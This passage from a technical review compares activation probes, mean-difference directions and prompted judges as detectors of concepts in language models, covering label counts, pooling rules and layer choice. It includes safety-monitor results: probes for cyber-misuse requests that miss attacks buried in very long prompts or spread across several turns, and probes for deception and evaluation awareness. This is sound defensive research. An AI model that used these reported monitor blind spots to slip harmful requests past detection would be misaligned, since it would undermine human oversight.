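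Tillman and Mossing also tested prompted probing, which asks the model about the concept but trains a probe on the last token's activation instead of using the model's answer. They suggest that the question causes the model to concentrate information about the concept in that activation. Without the question, the activation may reflect many other things, such as how the passage is likely to continue.

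The question had two templates. In the first, a description of the concept comes before the passage and the question comes after it. In the second, the passage comes first and the concept appears only afterwards. The second template needs much less computation when there are many concepts, because the passage's activations are the same whatever question follows and can be reused. For a 1,000-token passage and 20 concepts with 40 tokens of instructions each, the model processes 20 × 1,040 = 20,800 tokens with the first template and 1,000 + 20 × 40 = 1,800 with the second. The second template improved the probes almost as much as the first.

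Prompted probing still takes more compute than plain probing. Tillman and Mossing put each conversation as plain text into a single user message, so the model has to process the conversation again even if it has just taken part in it.

Prompted probing generally needed the fewest labels. Its lead over plain probing was largest when labels were scarce, and SAE probes caught up with it when labels were plentiful. Asking the model was a strong baseline, but all three kinds of probe could beat it with enough labels, and prompted probes needed fewer than plain ones to do so. The number needed varied between tasks. For harassment, the training data contained only about 600 positive passages, so any probe that beat asking did so with at most that many positive examples.

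With very few labels, there was probably little reason to train a probe. LAT performed about as well as prompted probing in that range, and it never beat asking the model directly.

Probes had their clearest advantage over prompting on SimpleQA, where all of them were much better at recognising correct answers. This may be partly because of how Tillman and Mossing selected the data. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions for which all five were correct or all five were wrong. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the kinds of question GPT-4o tends to get right, without judging the answer itself. Keeping each question's answers together in either the training or the test set prevents memorisation, but a probe could still use this shortcut.

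On film reviews, SAE probes did worse than the other probes when labels were scarce, an exception to their generally good results. Tillman and Mossing attribute this to taking the maximum over all tokens, since the last token already contains most of the information about sentiment.

Adding between 1 and 32 labelled examples to the judge's prompt didn't improve its answers, and on harassment and violence more examples tended to make them worse. The passages often run to hundreds of tokens, so the examples made the prompt very long. A judge can also be finetuned on labelled examples, which worked well in Martin and Roger's experiments. Tillman and Mossing didn't test this, but they mention that a much smaller model, finetuned for moderation on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods.

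A classifier that used both the prompted probe's score and the model's answer was about as good as the better of the two alone. Prompting did not improve SAE probes.

Tillman and Mossing also tested the harassment and violence probes on unfamiliar data. In one test, they trained the probes on English passages and tested them on other languages. In the other, they used single messages for either training or testing and multi-turn conversations for the other. Among probes that did equally well on familiar data, prompted probes matched or beat plain probes on unfamiliar data in all four cases, while SAE probes did worse than plain probes in two.

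The study probably understates how well prompting works. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the prompt, and the model answered without reasoning first. If prompting worked better, a probe would need more labelled examples to outperform it.

### A hundred labels can be plenty or too few

Hazenoot and colleagues retrained their probes on smaller sets of sentences from company reports and news. The table shows accuracy averaged over their four models.

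| Concept | 100 labels | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental topics | 91.1% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| Social topics | 86.5% | 88.4% | 89.2% | 90.2% | 81.8% |
| Corporate governance | 81.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% | 86.8% | 80.5% |

Probes trained on 100 labelled examples matched the models' own answers on average, and increasing the number to 1,000 added 3 to 6 percentage points. The probes' input also mentioned the concept, which is a form of prompted probing, so plain probes might need more labels.

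AxBench suggests that even fewer labels can be enough for its simpler concepts. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1, their method for detection and steering, on 6 to 144 examples for each of ten concepts and averaged the results over three random draws. Scores rose with more data at the earlier layers, but the trend for detection was less clear in the larger Gemma model. Performance eventually levelled off, so the standard 144 examples may be more than ReFT-r1 needs. Wu and colleagues did not run the same test for the probe or the mean difference.

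The number of labels needed also depends on how varied the concept is. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations and estimated how many were needed for half of the eventual improvement. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for whether a reply follows the user's instruction. When the training examples were all of the same kind as the test examples, the median was 7 to 11 for all three concepts, so individual kinds of instruction-following were not much harder to learn.

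The difference lay in how much one kind of example helps a probe detect another. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without good reason, for example, or by contradicting a document the user supplied, and learning to spot one of these failures helps relatively little with the other. But what a probe learns from one kind of high-stakes situation carries over almost fully to the others. If a concept is more like instruction-following, it is therefore better to label a few examples of each kind than many of one.

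Often only the positive examples are scarce. A company may have thousands of ordinary conversations but only a handful in which its model behaved dishonestly. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* trained probes on 1 to 10 positives, with either an equal number of negatives or far more. Averaged over the five best kinds of probe, the larger set of negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 for spam (1,750 negatives) and 0.055 for dishonesty (340 negatives). The benefit almost disappeared with 50 or more positives.

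Adding spam messages written by GPT-4o mini also helped, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. However, adding enough to multiply the number of spam examples by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated messages.

The spam test included only emails that the model had classified correctly when prompted with a few examples, so prompting it the same way again would have produced a perfect score. These results therefore don't show that a probe trained on ten positive examples is better than a judge.

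### From thousands of labels to a million

Many public datasets are too easy to show how much large numbers of labels help. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that probes were already close to their maximum performance on some of these datasets after 32 labels, so they built six harder ones, each with up to a million examples in closely matched pairs. In one pair, the true statement is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one replaces the army with the Marine Corps, so vocabulary alone is little help in telling them apart.

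Wu and Wei describe the results with a formula for a probe's error, defined as 1 − AUROC:

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀ / (D + D₀).

D is the number of labels, and the floor is the error that remains with unlimited labels. With no labels, the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. With D₀ labels, the probe's error is halfway between 0.5 and the floor. Larger models have a lower floor and need fewer labels to approach it. On true and false statements, D₀ was about 8,200 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 240 for one with 72 billion. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.53 with 100 labels, 0.68 with 1,000, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with a million. Its predictions were typically off by about 0.03.

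These figures are for a probe that reads every token at every layer and has 100,352 weights in the 7-billion-parameter model. A probe that reads only the last token at one layer has 3,584. The smaller probe's performance levelled off with fewer labels, but the larger one overtook it when labels were plentiful.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at Reflection AI in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They trained probes to find harmful parts of long conversations, using between 10 and 1,041,072 labelled chunks. Detection was still improving at the largest size. At 10,000 chunks, a probe with a memory of earlier tokens was about as good as one without it, but it gained more from additional data.

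A language model divided 52,387 conversations into about a million chunks, roughly 20 from each, and labelled them by working through a series of policy questions. Because many chunks come from the same conversation, they contain less independent information than a million separate conversations would.

Variety in the training data mattered at this scale too. Alfano and colleagues trained one probe on about 325,000 chunks from their own simulated attacks and another on about 316,000 chunks from a mixture of sources. They scored both by AUROC over false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. On conversations from outside the simulated attacks, the first probe scored 0.698 and the second 0.836.

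With this many labels, it is also possible to finetune a separate classifier. Even on the 2,000 sentences per concept in the company-report data, small finetuned classifiers were 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the best probe.

### Choosing a method by the number of labels

None of these studies varied the number of labels for every method on the same data, so the recommendations below are based on results from different tasks and models.

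| Labelled examples | Method to try first | Main evidence | Direct comparison these studies lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Prompted judge | Asking was a strong baseline for Tillman and Mossing | A judge against directions built from a few written sentences |
| About 10 | Prompted judge, or a probe with many extra negatives if a judge costs too much | LAT matched prompted probing with few labels but never beat asking | A judge, a mean difference and a probe with the same ten labels |
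| About 100 | Prompted probing, or a mean difference or plain probe if a further run of the model costs too much | Hazenoot and colleagues matched the models' own answers on average, and simple directions did well on AxBench with 144 examples | Prompted probing against a mean difference |
| About 10,000 | A probe with more weights or a memory of earlier tokens, or a finetuned classifier | With many labels, a larger probe overtook a smaller one in the study by Wu and Wei, and a probe with a memory pulled ahead of one without in the study by Alfano and colleagues | A mean difference against probes as labels increase from 100 to 10,000 |

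## Which tokens should be read, and how should their scores be combined?

AxBench's 144 training examples per concept contain around 14,000 answer tokens, but nobody labelled the individual tokens. Researchers therefore have to choose which tokens to train on and how to combine a new passage's token scores into a single score, a step called pooling. These choices may make little difference for a short sentence, but when a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains one harmful request, the pooling rule can determine whether a probe catches nearly every attack or almost none.

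### One label for many tokens

Wu and colleagues give every token the label of its passage, so most of their positive labels may be wrong. If only ten tokens in a 100-token answer about private schools are about the Golden Gate Bridge, the other 90 are also labeled positive for the bridge.

Logistic regression can still score the bridge tokens highest despite this. If a negative answer contributes another 100 ordinary tokens, and ordinary tokens look alike in both answers, the best probe gives each ordinary token a probability of 90/190, or about 0.47, and each bridge token a probability near 1.

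The mean difference can survive the wrong labels too. Let f be the share of tokens in positive passages that carry the concept, μ_c their average activation, and μ₀ the average activation of all other tokens. Then

w = f·μ_c + (1 − f)·μ₀ − μ₀ = f·(μ_c − μ₀).

The wrong labels make the direction shorter but don't turn it. The trouble starts when the ordinary tokens differ between the classes, as they may in AxBench, where different models wrote the positive and negative training passages. If those in the positive passages are shifted by d, the direction becomes

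w = f·(μ_c − μ₀) + (1 − f)·d.

With f = 0.1, the difference in style gets nine times the weight of the concept.

Some of the "wrong" labels are partly right, because a token's activation also reflects the tokens before it. The activations for words that follow a mention of the bridge may still contain some information about it.

One can also combine the token scores during training and compare only the combined score with the passage's label. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) train most of their probes this way in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A positive passage then needs a high combined score, but every "the" in it doesn't need a high score.

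### Six pooling rules

The table applies six rules to two invented passages of 1,000 tokens each. Ten adjacent tokens in the middle of the harmful passage score +5, as does a single token in the harmless one. All other tokens score −1. The score of token t is sₜ, and n is the number of tokens.

| Rule | Formula | Harmful passage | Harmless passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ | −1 | −1 |
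| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | −0.94 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | largest sₜ | 5 | 5 |
| Moving average | largest mₜ, where mₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·mₜ₋₁ and m₀ = 0 | 4.99 | 2 |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest (sₜ₋ₖ₊₁ + … + sₜ) / k | 5 | −0.4 |
| Attention weighting | Σ aₜ·sₜ / Σ aₜ, where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) | 2.60 | −0.22 |

The last token is the only one whose activation can reflect the whole passage. But the model uses that activation to predict what comes next, so the activation may retain little about a bridge mentioned 500 tokens earlier, and in the example it retains nothing.

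The mean barely separates the two passages. A threshold between −0.94 and −0.99 would work only if the means of harmless passages varied by less than 0.05. For a linear detector, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so a researcher who stores only average activations can combine scores only by taking their mean.

Taking the maximum detects the harmful tokens in a passage of any length, but it doesn't distinguish ten of them from a single stray token. The moving average, here with α = 0.5, halves the influence of earlier tokens at each step, so a single stray token still raises it to 2. A rolling mean over k = 10 tokens separates the passages best in this example, partly because the window is as long as the harmful stretch. With k = 100, the harmful passage would also score −0.4.

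An attention probe learns how much each token should count. A query vector q sets the token's weight, and a second vector v gives its score, sₜ = v·hₜ. The example assumes that q·hₜ is 5 for tokens scoring +5 and 0 for the others, so each high-scoring token gets about 148 times the weight of any other token. Attention probes often have several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and add up their results. The probe in EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* also has position weights, so a token's place in the passage can affect how much it counts.

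All of these rules take little compute to run while a model generates text. Even attention weighting needs only two running sums per head, one for the numerator and one for the denominator.

### Which rule AxBench used

Wu and colleagues say in their methods section that they take the maximum of the token scores, but in their results section that they take the mean. In the March 2025 version of their paper, they also give the maximum in the procedure for choosing SAE-A features and in an appendix. The instructions published with their code don't specify a rule. The maximum is more likely because three of the four descriptions give it, but the published scores could have come from either.

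The choice between the mean and the maximum may matter less on AxBench than elsewhere, because its answers are short. If ten tokens in a 100-token answer score +5 and the rest score −1, the mean is −0.4, compared with −1 for an answer that never mentions the concept. In a 1,000-token passage, the same ten tokens would raise the mean by only 0.06, rather than 0.6. The choice also makes no difference when an SAE feature misses a concept because it never fires in the passage, since it then scores 0 under both rules.

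The discrepancy complicates comparisons with later work. Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning and the HARP agent both score a passage by its best-matching token. If the original AxBench scores were averaged over tokens, part of any difference between them and the newer methods' scores would be due to the choice of pooling.

### Passages of ordinary length

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compares pooling rules, which combine a passage's activations into one vector, while holding the data and the rest of the method fixed. The benchmark covers 17 concepts, such as academic tone, hedging and toxicity, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most passages are 300 to 500 tokens long, and all come from public datasets of real text. Agarwal trained linear probes on 700 positive and 700 negative vectors per concept.

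Of 18 distinct rules, a window-based one called "hierarchical" came first, with an average AUROC of 0.780. The plain mean was also in the leading group. The last token, a common default, scored 0.764. The first token was among the worst, as expected, since its activation can't reflect later tokens.

The average gap between the best rule and the last token is only 0.016, partly because the average includes many concepts on which pooling could hardly matter. Six were so easy that every rule scored above 0.90, and a few, such as causation and contrast, stayed near chance. On the six concepts of middling difficulty, the hierarchical rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The last token's average score also varied more between models, by 0.026 compared with less than 0.009 for the mean.

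Still, Agarwal found that the method used to obtain the direction mattered more than the pooling method. Replacing the mean difference with a related method that normalises each pair of examples changed AUROC by about 0.15.

Learned attention weights do well on ordinary passages. Kramár and colleagues tested their probe designs on nine tasks from the SAE-Probes collection, using Gemma 2 9B. The median AUROC was 0.983 for an attention probe and 0.979 for both a rolling-window version and one based on maxima. Logistic regression from the earlier SAE study had a median of 0.951. The difference can't be attributed to pooling alone, because the newer probes also pass each activation through a small neural network before scoring it.

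Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding attention weights to ordinary probes removed most of the advantage that SAE probes gained from pooling.

### A harmful request in 900,000 tokens

The results are very different for long prompts. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, using activations from the layer halfway through the model. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data.

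For the test data, security experts wrote or selected short attacks and hard negatives such as a request to explain how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. Other test sets contained ordinary coding requests, jailbreaks, and conversations that turned malicious only after several messages.

The researchers made long prompts by adding whole code repositories to short requests. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

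The researchers chose each probe's threshold on short validation prompts and kept it fixed. They weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because real attacks are rare and they wanted almost no ordinary users to trigger the detector.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
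| Linear, mean | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Attention | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| MultiMax | 15% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0% | 82% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The probes differ by only a few percentage points on short attacks, but the mean-pooled linear probe missed almost all of the long ones. In the worked example, ten harmful tokens raise the mean score of a 1,000-token passage by 0.06. They raise the mean of a 900,000-token prompt by only 0.00007, which is far too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

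Attention weighting reduces this dilution but does not prevent it. If ten tokens each get 148 times the usual weight, together they count as much as 1,480 ordinary tokens. They outweigh the rest of a 1,000-token passage, where the example's attention score is 2.60, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens the score falls to −0.99.

MultiMax avoids dilution by replacing the weighted average with a maximum. Each head finds the single token that scores highest for it, and the probe adds up these maxima:

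score = Σ over heads j of (largest vⱼ·yₜ),

where yₜ is the activation after the small neural network. The price is that every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose one harmless token in a million crosses the threshold, independently of the others. A probe that uses a simple maximum would then flag 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts, but 59% of those with 900,000 tokens. With 20 heads, the probe adds 20 maxima that can all creep upwards as the prompt grows.

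The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes an attention-weighted average of the token scores in each rolling window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The rest of the prompt therefore can't dilute a harmful stretch, and a stray high-scoring token causes an alarm only if it outweighs its neighbours.

A probe's accuracy also depends on how it was trained, not just on the final pooling rule. A probe trained with rolling windows and then switched to MultiMax for the test missed 1.7% of long attacks and flagged 1.9% of harmless long prompts, about as good as the selected probe. One trained with ordinary attention and then switched to MultiMax flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. Results for several of the designs that used MultiMax at test time also varied widely between starting points, so the researchers preferred the rolling average.

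These error rates also mix two problems, poor ranking and a poorly placed threshold. The 20-head MultiMax probe missed no long attacks, so a higher threshold for long prompts might have removed many of its false alarms. Raising the threshold wouldn't help the mean-pooled probe, and lowering it would help only if the tiny shift an attack causes were larger than the normal differences between prompts.

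The number of long attacks in the test is uncertain. The paper gives both 436 and 1,718, but the miss rates of the probes trained only on short data all fit a total of 231. With 231 attacks, the selected probe would have missed seven and the mean-pooled probe 229. That difference is too large to be chance, but the gap between 1.7% and 3.0% would be only three attacks and could be.

Training on long prompts largely fixed the attention probe without any change to its design. But the activations of prompts with up to a million tokens didn't fit into the processors' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to generate about 2,500 probe designs. The search started with an attention probe and eventually produced designs that resemble MultiMax.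 The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts.

The long-prompt test suits local rules especially well, because each harmful request stays in one piece and is unrelated to the code around it. Attacks that develop over several messages were harder to detect. The selected probe missed 26% of them and flagged 11% of harmless security conversations built to resemble them. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5% of the attacks, but it flagged 75% of the harmless conversations, so it hardly distinguished the two.

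### Labels for chunks of a conversation

A detector can also learn from finer labels. Alfano and colleagues list seven recent probes for harmful or otherwise unwanted content, including their own. One learned from labels for whole conversations, three from labels for whole turns, two from labels for shorter chunks and one from labels for individual tokens.

Finer labels aren't always better. In Alfano and colleagues' data, a chunk is a distinct request, action or explanation, and it can contain both a harmful command and the reasoning that leads up to it. If only the command's tokens were labelled harmful, training would penalise a probe for flagging the reasoning, even though the command could still be stopped at that point.

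Conversation labels have the opposite problem. The 24,322 training conversations with harmful content average 9.6 harmful chunks each. If each conversation has the usual 20 or so labelled chunks, giving every chunk its conversation's label would mislabel about half of them. Many of the mislabelled chunks would be refusals or unrelated work.

Even a correctly labelled chunk contains many uninformative tokens. Alfano and colleagues therefore weight each token's loss by its current score, using a variant of a method from Anthropic:

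αₜ = exp(sₜ/η) / Σ exp(sᵢ/η), loss = Σ αₜ·ℓ(sₜ, y).

Here ℓ is the logistic loss, y is the chunk's label, and η controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With η = 1, three tokens scoring 4, 0 and −2 get weights of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002. In a harmful chunk, the probe needs to score only some tokens highly. In a harmless chunk, training most strongly lowers the score of the token closest to causing a false alarm. As η approaches 0, only the highest-scoring token counts, which amounts to maximum pooling during training.

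Alfano and colleagues compared chunk labels with conversation labels in three matched pairs of probes. In all three pairs, training on chunk labels made the probe better at locating harmful requests and replies, while training on conversation labels made probes better at recognising that a conversation contained harm somewhere. Refusals may partly explain this. A refusal is harmless but is strong evidence that the user asked for something harmful, so giving it a high score helps to classify the conversation but makes it harder to locate the harmful part.

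Whether a good score for the whole conversation is enough depends on what happens after an alarm. It may be enough if staff review flagged conversations later. But a system that intervenes while the model is writing has to let a refusal through and still stop a harmful command two messages later.

Chunk scores also need a threshold that accounts for conversation length. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 18% of harmless conversations with 20 chunks. Alfano and colleagues therefore chose final thresholds that flagged at most 1% or 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data.

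## How far does the ranking depend on layer, tuning and choice of concepts?

Wu and colleagues report that the mean-difference direction has the highest average AUROC on AxBench, but it doesn't come first in any of the four settings behind that average. The ranking looks less settled in the results for each layer and model than it does overall.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 |
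|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Prompted judge | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels (SAE-A) | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| Supervised steering vector (SSV) | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 |
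| LAT | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 |

ReFT-r1 ranks first in three of the four settings and sixth in the other, layer 31 of the larger model. The prompted judge ranks first at that layer, third at layer 20 of the same model, and sixth in both settings of the smaller model. Without layer 31, ReFT-r1 would have the highest average, 0.961, compared with 0.950 for the mean-difference direction.

### Two methods that ignore the layer

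The judge and the bag-of-words classifier use only the text, so the choice of layer can't affect them. Yet across settings, the judge's AUROC ranges from 0.910 to 0.943 and the classifier's from 0.904 to 0.931. These differences must come from the passages. Each setting has its own 500 concepts, taken from the features of a different SAE, and its ordinary negatives come from the Gemma model under study.

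New concepts and passages can therefore move a score by about 0.03, which is more than the spread among the top four averages (0.013) or the gap between the top two (0.002).

New passages can change the ranking because they don't affect every method equally. Between layer 20 of the smaller model and layer 20 of the larger one, the judge gained 0.019 and the word counter lost 0.027, a relative shift of 0.046, although neither method uses the layer. The mean-difference direction leads the probe by 0.022 at layer 20 of the larger model but trails it by 0.021 at layer 31. This relative shift of 0.043 is no larger than the one between the judge and the word counter, so it may have nothing to do with the layer.

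ReFT-r1's fall at layer 31 is harder to explain by the choice of concepts. From layer 20 to layer 31 of the larger model, its score fell by 0.097 and SSV's by 0.056, while the scores of the judge and the word counter rose slightly. ReFT-r1 and SSV both train a vector by its effect on the model's predictions. At layer 31 of 42, few layers remain to turn a changed activation into different predictions, which may make the vector harder to learn. Wu and colleagues also list only one set of training settings per model, and settings that suit layer 20 may not suit layer 31. AxBench can't separate these explanations because it doesn't test the same concepts at both layers.

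The paired t-tests that found no clear difference between the top three methods estimate whether a difference would persist with new concepts from the same lists, but not at another layer or in another model. If the four settings are treated as the sample instead, the mean-difference direction leads ReFT-r1 by 0.004 (standard error 0.016) and the judge by 0.013 (standard error 0.013). That is too little evidence to predict which of these methods would do best in a new model.

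Later methods are often tested in only one of the four settings. Rumbelow tested Exemplar Partitioning at layer 20 of the smaller model, where ReFT-r1 leads by a wide margin. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP at layer 31 of the larger model, where the judge leads. They chose about that depth because the SAE they compared HARP with performs well there. Either method could rank differently in the other three settings.

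### How much the layer matters elsewhere

The layer hardly matters for some concepts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared truth probes at the final layer of nine models with probes halfway and three-quarters of the way through. Only one of twelve comparisons showed a clear difference, a gain of 0.024 in AUROC. One such result among twelve 95% intervals could easily be due to chance.

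Other concepts are much more sensitive to the choice of layer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts to find a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. At the best layer, it had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models, but at several other layers it did worse than chance. In one 49-billion-parameter model, it worked well in the earliest layers and then fell to about chance. When the researchers averaged over all tokens instead of reading the last one, the middle layers of that model worked too, so a layer can look useless because of the pooling rule.

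Agarwal reports that rankings in PoolBench barely change between layers, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. But these correlations cover every combination of 17 concepts and 19 pooling rules, and the concepts differ greatly in difficulty, so a high correlation mostly means that easy concepts stay easy across layers. Two methods with similar scores could swap places without changing the correlation much.

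### More abstract concepts

Many of AxBench's concepts concern individual words, while PoolBench includes broader ones, such as planning and deference. The mean difference and logistic regression performed almost equally well on PoolBench too, with average AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.731 over three models. A direction from principal component analysis scored 0.706. RepE, which comes from the same 2023 work as LAT, scored 0.591.

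AUROC varied far more between concepts than between methods. Average AUROC ranged from 0.959 for planning to 0.389 for causation, so adding or removing a few concepts could change a benchmark's average by much more than the 0.006 gap between the two leading methods.

Agarwal attributes the lowest scores to a lack of information in the activations, but that should produce an AUROC near 0.5, not 0.39. The test design may explain the lower score. For causation and several other hard concepts, the negatives are the positive passages with the words that signal the concept removed. If cross-validation put one version of a passage in the training data and the other in the test data, the probe would have been trained on almost the same text with the opposite label, and would tend to misclassify the test passage.

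*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the mean difference with logistic regression for detecting three safety-relevant behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Both detectors were tested on data from outside the training sets.

| Test data | Layer (of 32) | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, where only the scenario makes an answer deceptive | 12 | Mean difference, averaged over tokens | 0.992 |
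| Deception, where honest and deceptive answers differ | 12 | Logistic regression, averaged over tokens | 0.706 |
| High-stakes conversations | 20 | Logistic regression, averaged over tokens | 0.774 |
| Agreeing with a user's false arithmetic | 19 | Mean difference, last token | 0.879 |

The mean difference does better on the first and last tests, and logistic regression does better on the two in between. The first test is weak evidence of which is better, because it has 54 examples and four of the five detectors scored above 0.95. The result on the last test depends heavily on pooling. The replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final word, so averaging over tokens makes them harder to tell apart.

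The choice of pooling can reverse the ranking of methods. On the two deception tests combined, logistic regression had the best result of all, 0.722, when averaged over tokens. On the last token it scored only 0.571, below the mean difference at 0.696.

The choice of model may matter more than either. Bajwa and Poesio point out that an earlier logistic regression probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.964 on the test in the second row, while their best detector scored 0.706.

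Neither study included a prompted judge, but the company-report study by Hazenoot and colleagues did, and its results also showed that the size of the probe's lead depended on the concept.

### Who gets tuned

Wu and colleagues tuned each trainable method separately, but the number of options varied. For the smaller Gemma model, the listed values allow 192 combinations each for the probe and ReFT-r1, 48 for SSV and 24 for the word counter. The mean difference has nothing comparable to tune, which makes its first place more impressive. Wu and colleagues list no search for the judge, although they had found by trial that its ratings improved when it gave an explanation first.

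Tuning on ten of the test concepts can't have inflated the averages much. If tuning raised a method's AUROC on those ten by 0.05, its average over 500 concepts would rise by only 0.001.

Choosing layers with one method can also favour that method. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layers with the mean difference and then used the same layers for logistic regression. They acknowledge a mild bias towards the mean difference, though logistic regression still won two of the four tests. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) instead used logistic regression to find the five best layers of Llama 3.3 70B, and compared it with the mean difference only on those layers. Logistic regression won, and the paper used it for all the other models.

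Even a simple baseline can score poorly because of unsuitable training settings. On nine public datasets, the linear probe trained by Kramár and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for logistic regression from an earlier study. They attribute the gap to settings chosen for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. The earlier classifier also used only the last token, so pooling may account for some of the difference. Even so, the 0.14 gap is about ten times the difference between first and fourth place on AxBench.

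### Choosing the winner on the test data

Trying many configurations inflates the best score, even when all the configurations are equally good. Suppose 40 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.75, and chance variation in the test passages gives each score an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest-scoring layer will score about 0.79 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations and therefore similar errors, so the real effect is usually smaller.

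Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates the reported score by an amount that varies a lot. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), reporting the best of 12 layers instead of choosing the layer on separate data raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on brain recordings, found an average inflation of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared to beat the model's output only when the layer was chosen on the test data.

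Some published best-layer scores are hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gives an AUROC of 0.707 for the best layer of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, but the average over its layers is 0.480. The best layer may contain the concept, or it may have scored highest of the 41 by chance.

Nested cross-validation avoids the problem. Researchers hold out part of the data, choose the layer by cross-validation on the rest, test it on the held-out part, and repeat this with different splits. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used 50 splits. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 of them, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, so little can be concluded from any single "best" layer.

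Even at a properly chosen layer, a good score may not show that a probe detects the intended concept. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) examined cases where a model's memory conflicts with the text in its prompt. A probe trained on other data scored 0.94 at its best layer and 0.18 at layer 11. The 0.94 was still far better than chance after a correction for searching many layers. But at many layers, arbitrary directions separated the classes about as well as the probe did, so the probe's score at those layers was poor evidence that it had found the conflict.

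### A hundred starting points

Results for probes with small neural networks also vary with the seed, which sets the random numbers they start from. The table gives the test loss, a weighted average of error rates, for four of the designs that Kramár and colleagues trained with 100 seeds each.

| Probe | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
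| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Rolling attention with 20 heads, switched to MultiMax for the test | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 |

Across designs, choosing the seed on validation data reduced test loss by a median of 0.003 and an average of 0.008. The design mattered much more. Kramár and colleagues report a drop from 0.064 for the linear probe to 0.025 for the best design, although the lowest median in their full results is 0.027. The linear probe's unsuitable training settings could explain some of this drop, but the mean-pooled probe also missed nearly all attacks in long prompts, and better settings are unlikely to fix that.

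The last column shows how much selecting seeds on test data could distort a ranking. If each probe were judged by its best seed, the ordinary attention probe would come first, and the 20-head design, which has the worst median of the four, would tie with the selected probe. The linear probe would gain almost nothing, because its result hardly depends on the seed.

### What a fair comparison would require

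Every method, including the judge, should get the same number of attempts. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for their language-model classifiers and found no significant improvement, but eight is far fewer than the 100 seeds per probe design. If one method gets its own best layer, the others should too, and those layers should be chosen on data not used in the final test.

The analysis should then account for luck in selection. Kramár and colleagues resampled their seeds to simulate repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of the best of 100. The selected probe beat both linear probes every time but beat a design found by AlphaEvolve only 51% of the time, so those two are effectively tied. For concepts, paired tests on the same passages similarly help account for chance, and the spread across concepts shows whether an average hides failures. Agarwal decided before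 the main experiment that differences below 0.05 AUROC on a single concept would be too small to detect reliably.

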